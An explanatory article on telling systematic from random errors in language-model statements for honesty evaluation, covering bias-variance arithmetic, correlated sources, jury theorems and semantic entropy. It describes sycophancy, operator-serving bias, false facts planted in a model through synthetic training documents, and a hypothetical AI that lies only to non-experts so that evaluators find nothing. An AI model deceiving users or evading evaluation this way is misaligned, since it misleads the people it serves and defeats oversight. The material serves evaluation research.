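# Systematic and random errors in AI statements as a dimension of honesty evaluation

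## What makes an error systematic, and how that differs from a lie

Statisticians divide a measuring instrument's error into a random part, which changes from one reading to the next, and a systematic part, which stays the same. Researchers who evaluate AI systems apply this division to false statements, because two systems with the same number of wrong answers can be wrong in different ways. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. A second model that answered "15 June" every time would also score zero out of three. Someone who asked the first model twice would notice the conflicting answers, but repeating the question would not expose the second model's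 error.

The repeated date is not necessarily a lie, although it looks more like one than the scattered dates do. A lie involves a relation between what a system states and what it believes or stands to gain, and repetition alone does not establish either relation.

### How one question yields many answers

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. To produce an answer, the software draws one fragment according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because each draw involves chance, the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely fragment, which produces what is called the greedy answer. At higher temperatures, less likely fragments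 come up more often.

Training shapes the probabilities in stages. Developers first train a base model only to predict text from a large corpus. They then turn it into an assistant, partly through preference tuning, which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer or that a reward model scores highly. The reward model learns to predict people's preferences from their choices between competing answers.

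### Systematic, random and directional error

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" in repeated measurements. It defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably around the average of an infinite number of repetitions. Averaging more answers therefore reduces the random error but leaves the systematic error unchanged.

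For numerical answers the division is exact. If $X$ is the model's answer and $\theta$ the true value, then

$$E[(X-\theta)^2] = (E[X]-\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

where the first term on the right is the squared bias (the systematic part) and the second is the variance (the random part). Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right count is 1, and ten independent trials all gave 2 or 3. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that the ten answers split evenly. The average is then 2.5, the squared bias 2.25 and the variance 0.25, so nine tenths of the error is systematic even though the answers varied. A thousand more trials would not bring the average any closer to 1. Nutrition researchers face the same difficulty when they ask people what they eat, and the Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error* warns them that repeat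 measures cannot remove an error that keeps departing from the truth in one direction.

Most statements can't be averaged, because two wrong surnames, for example, have no midpoint. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines *systematic examination error* for labels like these. In its example, the correct label is B. One set of examinations yields 8 Bs, 9 Cs, 8 Ds and 4 Es, and another yields 16 Bs, 9 Cs and 4 Es. The systematic error consists of C and E, the wrong labels that appear in both sets. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter criterion for what it calls a self-consistent error. The term applies only if the greedy answer and fifteen further samples at temperature 0.5 are all wrong and all have the same meaning. If a model gave the same wrong date in fourteen samples and the right one in the fifteenth, the error would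 not count as self-consistent.

The choice of formula can change whether an error counts as systematic or random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) report error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that is due to variance. A score of 0 means that all errors repeat. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) argues that this measure counts nearly all of a question's error as variance whenever the most common answer is correct. A model that gives the right date six times in ten and the same wrong date the other four would score close to 1, as though its errors had no pattern. Under the IUPAC definition, however, the wrong date is a systematic error because it keeps recurring.

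A directional error is a systematic error that favours something identifiable, such as the user's opinion or one political side. Always giving the date as 15 June is not directional, because the date favours nobody. An assistant that overstates the merits of whatever product its operator sells makes a directional error, even if it never repeats the same false claim.

### Systematic relative to what

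Whether an error counts as systematic depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. Metrologists have long recognised this. *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, notes that a random component can become systematic, and the reverse, when the same quantity is used differently in a measurement. For example, a hospital analyser might read slightly high all Monday and slightly low all Tuesday. A technician who works only on Monday would see a constant offset, but in a month of pooled readings the daily offsets would look like scatter.

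Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss (2025), in *Distinguishing Constant and Variable Bias in Systematic Error*, dispute the usual conclusion that such an offset "becomes" random over time. In their model, the long-run variance is the sum of the scatter within a single session and the variance of the shifting bias, and they insist that the second term stays systematic however it looks in the pooled data. Their disagreement with other metrologists is partly about whether "random" describes the source of an error or its behaviour over a given set of measurements. Software engineers often go by the source. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) defines systematic errors as those that share a common cause, such as a term missing from a dictionary, so that one repair removes many of them. By that definition, DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays might well be systematic, since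 a missing fact and a tendency to guess could have caused all three. But behaviour is the more usable criterion for language models, because outsiders can seldom see what causes a model's errors but can observe how its answers behave under stated conditions if they ask often enough.

Even within machine learning, whether an error counts as systematic depends on what is varied between repetitions. Hägele and colleagues point out that researchers classically estimate bias and variance by retraining a model many times with different random seeds or data. They instead keep one trained model fixed and vary the sampling and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. The two procedures can classify the same falsehood differently. If a trained model always gives the same wrong date, but each retraining would have produced a different date, the error is systematic under their procedure and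 random under the classical one. Hägele and colleagues add that bias exists only relative to a target. Where people dispute the right answer, an evaluator can still measure how much a model's answers vary, but has to justify a target before calling a consistent tendency in those answers an error.

### Four comparisons

Evaluators of language models mostly rely on four comparisons.

| What the evaluator changes | What stays fixed | Sign of a systematic error |
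|---|---|---|
| The random draw (repeated samples) | Model and exact wording | The same wrong answer, or the same lean, keeps returning |
| The wording | Model and meaning of the question | The error survives paraphrase |
| Who asks, or who benefits | Model, facts and the rest of the prompt | The error follows the person or interest predictably |
| The model | Question and wording | Several models give the same wrong answer |

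*Latent Coherence* (2026) uses a simple form of the second comparison to study the gap between the probability a model states and the one that probability theory requires given the model's other answers. It writes the gap on item $i$ under wording $k$ as $r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}$, where $\mu_i$ persists under all three wordings tried ("What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that...", "Estimate the probability that...") and $e_{ik}$ is noise that varies with the wording. Only $\mu_i$ is evidence of a lasting inconsistency.

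The third comparison usually relies on paired prompts, which are identical except for one feature, such as the opinion that the user states. The JCGM's phrase "varies in a predictable manner" applies here. For example, a model might overstate a tax cut's benefits to supporters and understate them by the same amount to opponents. The errors would cancel over a mix of users, and an evaluator who ignored who was asking would mistake them for noise. But an evaluator who knew each user's opinion could predict them. This is sycophancy, which means sacrificing accuracy to agree with the user.

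An error can also be systematic across one model's samples but not shared by other models. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same errors consistently. Drawing more samples from the first model would never expose such an error, but checking its answers against a second model's often could.

Some studies vary several factors at once. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which analyzes language models' errors in judging transcripts, divides the variation in error among the model, the prompt, the item, the transcript and their interactions. It separates these sources because the same total error can come from a poorly chosen prompt, a bias shared by all the models, or material that is hard to judge, and only the prompt is easy for a developer to fix.

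### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish a system's statements from its beliefs, and both from the world. For every statement $S$:

- Truthful: if the system states $S$, then $S$ is true.
- Honest: if the system states $S$, then it believes $S$.
- Undeluded: if the system believes $S$, then $S$ is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. An honest but badly informed system can state many falsehoods while believing everything it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) uses "accuracy" for how well a system's beliefs match the world, which is a matter of degree, whereas "undeluded" describes an ideal. Elsewhere, "accuracy" commonly means the share of a model's answers that are correct, and this looser usage makes it easy to mistake a well-informed model for an honest one.

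Both groups also define lying, but differently. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that departs from the system's belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Evans and colleagues doubt that one can ascribe beliefs to most present systems, and they define a lie without reference to belief, as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They suggest testing for this by imagining changes to the facts, or to what the speaker stands to gain, and checking which of the two the statement follows. The "always 15 June" error shows no sign of being a lie under either definition. A directional error comes closer to meeting the second, since it may follow someone's interest and ignore the facts, but it would count as a lie only if the speaker benefits and the selection is strong. Evans and colleagues note that people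 with self-serving biases show a weak form of the same pattern without deliberate deception.

Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else. By that definition, the model that always answers "15 June" to a neutral question believes it, so it is inaccurate but honest. The model that gives three different dates has no belief about the date that its answers could contradict. Consistency under neutral questioning is therefore, if anything, evidence of sincerity.

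### Where a repeated falsehood can come from

Systematic errors may come from bad data. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One of the 24 facts was that cakes bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F). For most kinds of fact, the model used the planted fact in tasks that only touched on it, such as writing code for a smart oven, and kept using it even when told that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. The planted facts also often resembled real knowledge in the model's internal activity. False documents are therefore enough to produce a consistent error that behaves much like a sincere mistake, but the experiment doesn't show how many errors in ordinary models arise this way. Tan and colleagues,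 who studied self-consistent errors that nobody had planted, suggest common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, but don't settle the question.

Training incentives are another source of error. If a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, and abstaining has an expected score of zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise models for such tests teach them to guess. A model asked for a date may guess different dates or repeat the same one, but the incentive is the same in both cases. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a stronger claim about preference tuning, contending that reward models maximise satisfaction and give truth no weight. That argument is philosophical, with no experiment behind it,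 and it overreaches, since Kalai and colleagues cite work in which preference tuning reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an assistant's explicit claims in marketplace scenarios with estimates of the assistant's internal beliefs, before and after tuning on human feedback. It reports that such tuning can make assistants more prone to making claims without regard for truth.

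A system may also state a falsehood that it does not believe. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Qwen3 usually produces falsehoods when asked about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, but occasionally answers truthfully. The researchers infer from these occasional true answers that the model probably has the correct facts. They would have had less reason to suspect this if Qwen3 had always repeated the falsehood. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model trained on conflicting accounts might also occasionally produce the true one without believing either.

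These origins can overlap, since an incentive can produce a sincere mistake. Evans and colleagues describe "strategic delusion", in which training rewards a false statement but also penalises dishonesty, so the easiest way for the system to satisfy both is to believe the falsehood.

Any of these histories could have produced fifteen identical wrong answers. Changing the context gives an evaluator more evidence, but a falsehood that disappears in a new context doesn't prove concealment. One model that Slocum and colleagues trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but then identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

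## Why a repeated falsehood may matter more than a scattered one

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. System A always answers 110, while system B's answers vary around an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so for a single answer it is $10^2 + 0 = 100$ for A and $0 + 10^2 = 100$ for B. On this measure, someone who asks once and knows nothing about either system's error pattern has no reason to prefer B.

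The difference appears when someone averages several answers. With 25 independent answers from A, the mean squared error stays at 100 because every answer is off by the same 10. With 25 from B, it falls to $100/25 = 4$, so the average typically misses by about 2. B's user can also estimate that error from the spread of the answers, since a standard deviation of 10 gives a standard error of $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$. The same calculation for A gives a standard error of zero, although the average is still 10 too high.

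The same difference can matter when the answers go to many people. Suppose 1,000 shopkeepers each need 100 units of stock and each ask once how many to order. If they all use A, they order 10,000 units too many in total. If they use B, their combined order typically misses the right total by about 316 ($10\sqrt{1000}$), because shops that order too much offset shops that order too little. A wholesaler supplying all of them would much prefer that they used B. But the offsetting helps only if stock can move between shops. Otherwise, the shopkeepers face the same mean squared error with either system, however many of them there are. Errors in medical doses, for example, don't offset, since an overdose in one patient does nothing for another who received too little.

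### Sources that share their errors

B's advantage also depends on its answers being independent. Suppose that a user instead consults $n$ sources, each right on average with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $n$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

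$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

With $\sigma^2 = 100$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $n = 25$, the variance is 52, compared with 4 for independent sources. The 25 sources are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones ($100/52$). Adding more hardly helps, because the variance never falls below 50, the level two independent sources would give. In general, correlated sources are equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent ones, so even with a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten.

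| Answers averaged | Mean squared error if every answer is 110 | If errors are independent | If errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | about 50 |

One way to read the formula is to split each source's error into a part that all the sources share, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a private part, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging removes only the private part. On any one question the shared part acts as a bias, even if it averages to zero over many questions, so the sources can all err in the same direction on one question without favoring any direction overall. This can happen when people compare answers they got from the same chatbot, or from different chatbots to the extent that those models make the same mistakes.

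### Majority votes

A majority vote does for yes-or-no answers roughly what averaging does for numbers. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when it succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of his result. If each voter is right with the same probability $p > 1/2$, and the voters' errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (for odd numbers of voters). It approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles at $p$, which is more than half. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 25 is right about 85% of the time.

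Voters can fail to be independent even if they don't influence one another. For example, a lying witness can mislead twelve jurors who never speak to each other. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and so more likely that the other jurors got it wrong too. The encyclopedia entry lists several causes that voters can have in common, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and heat or noise in the room.

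Suppose that the available evidence is sound on 80% of questions and misleading on the other 20%. Each source has a 70% chance of being right when the evidence is sound and a 30% chance when it is misleading, and the sources otherwise err independently. A single source is then right 62% of the time. If 25 such sources were fully independent, their majority would be right about 89% of the time, but with the shared evidence it is right only about 79% of the time. Adding more sources cannot raise this above 80%. On the questions with misleading evidence, adding sources increases the error rate, since a single source is wrong 70% of the time and a majority of 25 is wrong about 98% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved the general version of this result in 2013. Under their assumptions, as a group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the shared facts point towards the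 truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) credits Krishna Ladha with showing in 1992 that majority votes in very large groups still converge on the truth when voters are correlated, if the average covariance between them is small enough. Pivato extends this to many other voting rules and to numerical averages, provided the average covariance becomes small as the population grows. This can happen even when people talk to each other, as long as their social network is not too densely connected and nobody is too influential. But if everyone gets their facts from one chatbot, the average covariance does not shrink as more people join.

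Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, model jurors who respond to a shared body of evidence and have no separate access to the truth. As Pivato summarises their result, a population that relies on a few unreliable sources can't be more reliable than those sources, however large it is. But correlation alone does not determine how much reliability a majority loses. Kaniovski (2008) proved one theorem for juries of equally competent members in which positive correlation makes the jury less reliable and negative correlation makes it more reliable, and another identifying cases in which correlation has no effect.

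A scattered error can also become a shared one. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, 2026) separates noise in how people understand information from noise in what they produce for others. Noise in understanding sometimes helped a group correct itself, whereas noise in production could become common evidence and stabilise a consensus on an error. If a chatbot invents a date in a private conversation, it may mislead one person. If that person puts the date on a web page that others cite, it can become a source of correlated error, even though the chatbot would probably have given a different date to the next person who asked.

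### A standard that ignores motive

The arithmetic so far counts a falsehood in a misprinted table the same as one in a swindler's sales pitch. Evaluators who care about honesty might want to distinguish the two, but Evans and colleagues propose starting with a standard that does not. Under it, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. An evaluator would consider what information the system had, how well AI systems of the time could understand the topic, and how much certainty the subject allows, but not why the system made the statement.

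There are practical reasons to judge AI statements without considering motive or belief. A developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might build one so opaque that nobody could identify its beliefs. A network of AI systems might also state a falsehood that no system in it disbelieves, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who wasn't told the truth. An evaluator who penalises every falsehood the system should have recognised will catch many lies without having to prove that they are lies.

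A score built on this standard can leave out the direction of errors altogether. The simplest measure that Evans and colleagues consider is the average number of negligent falsehoods per claim, question or conversation. They also suggest weighting each claim by $(1 - \text{accuracy})^a$, where accuracy runs from 0 for an obvious falsehood to 1 for a clear truth, and a higher $a$ puts more weight on the worst falsehoods. With $a = 2$, one obvious falsehood counts as much as four claims of accuracy 0.5. This weighting reflects how bad each error is, but not whether the errors are in the same direction. A financial assistant that makes twenty false claims, all in favour of its operator's fund, would score the same as one that makes twenty equally bad claims, half of them against the fund.

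Evans and colleagues leave room for a later standard under which it would matter whether untruths were "motivated rather than random". This distinction is narrower than the one between systematic and random error, since an AI that repeatedly gives the same wrong birthday has no apparent motive. Their counterfactual test for lies could separate motivated falsehoods from the rest. In its more precise form, a falsehood is a lie if, across many nearby worlds where the facts differ, or where the speaker or its developer had learned different things, the statement correlates very strongly with what benefits the speaker and very little with the facts.

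One of their examples is an AI system that sells hats. The system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only UVB, one part of the ultraviolet range. An evaluator could imagine a world in which the claim is true, and another in which the seller would earn more by admitting the flaw. If the claim changes with what the seller would earn but not with what the hat blocks, it looks like a lie. If the system makes the same claim in every world, the claim doesn't vary and so can't correlate with anything. By this definition, a falsehood that stays the same whatever the speaker stands to gain is not a lie, however often the system repeats it.

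Lies deserve separate attention because of the harm they could do. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought the falsehoods of GPT-3, a language model of the time, usually did little damage, because it was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it and because few of its falsehoods were both believable and important. A system that chooses its statements for their effect would not have these accidental safeguards. It could even lie to the people who know least about a topic and tell the truth to those who know more, so that nobody able to spot the falsehoods would see them. Its errors would be highly systematic, but an evaluator who posed as an expert would find none of them.

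Shared incentives can also make negligence harder to detect. One way to test whether a falsehood was negligent is to put other AI systems in the same situation and see whether they do better. A hat-selling system's false claim about a hat's protection was negligent if almost all other hat-selling systems would describe the protection more accurately or say that they don't know. Evans and colleagues warn that this test fails if all the systems in a field have similar incentives and therefore make similar false statements. They suggest that evaluators could develop their own AI system for comparison, but doing so for many fields would be expensive, and it would be hard to decide how heavily the system should favour truthfulness over the field's main task.

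The frequency of falsehoods can also mislead evaluators. A system is calibrated if, for example, the statements it assigns a 90% probability are true about 90% of the time. Evans and colleagues point out that a system could assign 90% to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one, and still be perfectly calibrated. If it chose the false statement strategically, it would resemble a person who is scrupulously truthful except for one high-stakes lie. They therefore suggest that evaluators also look for the worst falsehoods a system can produce, check where possible whether its statements match its beliefs, and ask whether its training could have rewarded lying. If a system is usually truthful and its statements always match its apparent beliefs, they consider this good evidence that its rare falsehoods are not optimised to cause harm.

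### The case for counting noise equally

None of this shows that a systematic error is worse in itself. The statistical argument needs three premises: someone combines the answers in a way that lets errors offset or outvote one another, the scattered errors are close to independent, and nobody knows enough about the repeated error to correct for it. All three can fail, and they often do in the situations covered by the best-known case for taking noise seriously.

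*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about variability in judgements that should be identical, such as the sentences that different judges give for the same crime. Harvard Law School's summary of the book, also titled *Noise*, describes their complaint that people and organisations commonly ignore this kind of error. Thought Economics reports Kahneman's point that squared bias and squared noise contribute to total error on the same basis. If a system has a bias of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, its mean squared error is 200, and halving either one reduces it to 125. An evaluator who scored only bias would give the developer no credit for halving the noise.

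Noise can also be very large. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony describes an investment firm that asked all its analysts to value one company from the same financial data. Any two analysts differed by 44% on average, and the firm's leaders had not expected so much variation. Sibony adds that most decisions probably contain no obvious directional error, only many errors in different directions. If the same is true of most questions people ask chatbots, an evaluator who looks only for directional error will miss most of the error. Evidence about investment analysts can't show whether this is true of chatbots, so it would have to be tested.

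Averages also mean little to someone who gets only one answer. A defendant who is sentenced too harshly isn't helped by another judge being too lenient with someone else. Similarly, a patient who asks a chatbot once whether two drugs are safe to take together could die from a single random error. Which system is safer in such cases depends on how large an error must be to cause harm. Suppose that B's errors follow a normal distribution. If only errors above 20 are dangerous, A is always safe, while B causes harm about once in 22 uses. If any error above 5 is dangerous, A always causes harm, and B does so about 62% of the time. The systems have the same mean squared error in both situations, so using it to argue for equal weight assumes that harm grows roughly with the square of the error.

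People can also correct a known and stable bias. Someone who knows that A always answers 10 too high can subtract 10 and get the right answer the first time, but no such adjustment would help with a single answer from B. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots all land in the same place, away from the bull's-eye. An observer can predict where the next shot will land and has good reason to look for a cause.

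Correcting for a bias requires that someone know the true answers to comparable questions, that the bias carry over to new questions, and that the user be told about it. Discovering that an AI got one person's birthday wrong gives no offset to apply to the next person's. A user may suspect that a shopping assistant favours its operator's products without knowing how much to discount its praise. If the bias changes with the user's opinions, the correction has to change too. The argument therefore works best for numerical errors that a developer can measure against a reference, and poorly for the isolated false facts that make up many of a chatbot's mistakes.

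Noise also makes bias harder to find, so even an evaluator who cares only about systematic errors has a reason to want less of it. If answers have a standard deviation of 10, an evaluator needs about 100 independent answers with known true values to detect a bias of 2, because the standard error is then 1 and the bias is two standard errors. If the standard deviation were 2, four answers would give the same standard error.

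Whether variation is useful depends on what people do with it. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says that noise is very useful where there is a process of selection, as in evolution, but is otherwise just a drawback. A mathematician who asks a model for ten proofs and checks each one benefits from variation because one of them may be right, whereas ten copies of the same faulty proof would be useless. Someone who accepts the first answer does no selecting and so doesn't get this benefit. Kahneman, Krakauer and colleagues (2022), in *An exchange of letters on the role of noise in collective intelligence*, debate whether noise inhibits groups or helps them discover solutions. For chatbots, the answer probably depends on whether users check the output.

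Algorithms can replace random error with systematic error. Sibony argues that an algorithm removes noise because it gives the same judgement every time, but he accepts that it may introduce a systematic bias if it was trained on biased human judgements. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, similarly expects algorithms to counteract some human biases but warns that they can perpetuate discrimination. Language models that sample their answers still produce noise, so they can have both problems. When one model replaces many human advisers, errors also become more correlated, even if they are no more frequent. If a thousand doctors each misdiagnose a different 5% of cases, a second opinion will catch many of the mistakes. If they all defer to one system that consistently misdiagnoses the same 5%, a second opinion will catch none, although each patient's risk from a single consultation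 is unchanged.

### Disputed truths and political capture

Jury theorems, like measures of bias, need a correct answer to compare judgments against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges that this answer must be correct independently of how the group decides. Some critics doubt that political and moral questions have such answers. The entry replies that in politics the question is often ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election, for example, may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and the correct answers could be different candidates. An evaluator who asks a chatbot whether a policy "works" likewise has to define "works" before scoring its reply.

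Even a precise question may lack an agreed answer. For example, Evans and colleagues note that people can reach opposite conclusions about how minimum wage laws affect unemployment without making any obvious mistake. They suggest treating a confident claim on either side as negligent and allowing a suitably hedged one. The evaluator would then not have to decide who is right, but could still check whether a system hedges its claims on one side of a dispute and states those on the other side flatly.

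Whoever runs the evaluation may also have an interest in the result. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for propaganda or censorship. They note that powerful groups often want a particular verdict on questions where the evidence is unclear, but can also want one where the evidence is clear, as with evolution and intelligent design. To reduce the danger, they propose letting AI systems express unconventional views with suitable caveats and not binding evaluators too closely to their past verdicts.

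Accuracy scores and direction scores both need an answer key, so the danger of capture is not a reason to score accuracy instead of direction. But scoring direction also requires judging which side each falsehood favours and which topics belong in the test. If the answer key leans to one side, a system that leans the same way will appear unbiased, and a longer test built on the same key will not correct this.

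An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by measuring things that need no answer key. Sibony's investment firm measured the disagreement among its analysts without knowing what the company was worth. Paired prompts can similarly show that a chatbot's answer depends on the user's opinion, even if the evaluator doesn't know which answer is true.

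## Asking the same question many times

Like paired prompts, repeated sampling can reveal some of a model's errors without an answer key. A model that gives five different dates for one event must be wrong at least four times. Agreement is harder to interpret, because fifteen identical answers may all be correct or all repeat the same mistake.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known measure of this variation is semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) develops an idea that three of the team had published the year before. The method is designed to detect confabulations, defined in the paper as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random draw. In one example, a model is asked several times for the target of the cancer drug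 sotorasib. Sometimes it gives the right target, KRAS G12C, and sometimes it gives KRAS G12D.

Comparing answers word by word would exaggerate the variation, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore compares meanings. The software samples several answers and checks whether they entail each other. If answer A implies answer B and B implies A, the two go into the same group. A general-purpose language model can make this judgement, and so can a smaller model trained to recognise entailment. The software then works out the probability $p_c$ of each group, either by adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in it or, if the developer doesn't disclose those, by counting the answers. The semantic entropy is

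$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

With the counting version, 15 answers that split evenly over three meanings have an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and a split of 14 to 1 gives about 0.24. Fifteen answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong, because the formula doesn't take correctness into account.

The software sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. OATML (2024), the Oxford research group behind the method, describes the opposite mistake in a blog post also titled *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When asked which organ encephalitis inflames, the model sometimes answered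 "brain" and sometimes "central nervous system", and the software treated these as equivalent. OATML recommends checking real examples before relying on the method, and estimates that it takes about ten times as much computation as asking once.

Farquhar and colleagues scored the method by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, while entropy calculated from exact wordings averaged 0.691. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The test counted every wrong answer, including kinds of error the method was not meant to catch. Farquhar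 and colleagues take the good score as a sign that confabulations made up a large part of the models' errors. That may well have been true of these models, which date from 2023, but it need not be true of later ones.

The method also works on longer texts, with some extra steps. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and they extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software calculated the entropy over those answers and the original claim. The researchers used questions instead of regenerating whole sentences because a second attempt at a sentence might describe the person's family where the first had described their profession.

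Farquhar and colleagues don't aim to detect three kinds of error: consistent mistakes learned from bad data, such as common misconceptions; lies told "in pursuit of a reward"; and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar again warned that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

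These exclusions matter for honesty evaluation because a lie that a model repeats fifteen times has an entropy of 0, the same as a well-known fact. High entropy doesn't rule out dishonesty either, since errors can lean in the same direction without repeating the same claim.

Using the method as a filter also changes which errors users see. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right every time, gives scattered wrong answers to 20 and repeats the same wrong answer to 10. If the developer makes it decline the 20 questions with high entropy, its accuracy on the rest rises from 70% to 87.5%, but asking again will not expose any of the 10 remaining errors.

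Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, show how much the choice of questions matters. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, computed from five samples per question, had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of only 0.58. Mean entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so wrong answers varied slightly more, but too little to be of much use. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.92.

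### Errors that survive every sample

Tan and colleagues measured how common the excluded errors are, at least those that repeat exactly. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model repeated it in all fifteen samples at temperature 0.5, and as inconsistent otherwise. They tested five Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models (1 to 70 billion) on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

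Self-consistent errors can become a larger share of a model's mistakes without becoming more common. Suppose that a small model makes 100 self-consistent and 300 inconsistent errors, and a large one makes 100 and 60. The large model is much more accurate, but self-consistent errors make up nearly two thirds of its mistakes, compared with a quarter of the small model's. Asking again is therefore less likely to change a wrong answer from the large model.

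But the count depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives one wrong answer 80% of the time and a different answer 20% of the time. The chance that fifteen samples all agree on the first answer is $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5%. If each answer is a single token, halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises the first to 94%. The chance of fifteen matching samples is then about 40%. Fifteen matching samples also can't show that a model never gives another answer, because a model that does so 5% of the time will still produce fifteen matching samples in nearly half of such tests.

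Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could tell self-consistent errors from right answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions are typical.

| Detection method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's word fragments | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
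| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states for another dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| The same classifier combined with one for a second model | 0.83 | 0.94 |

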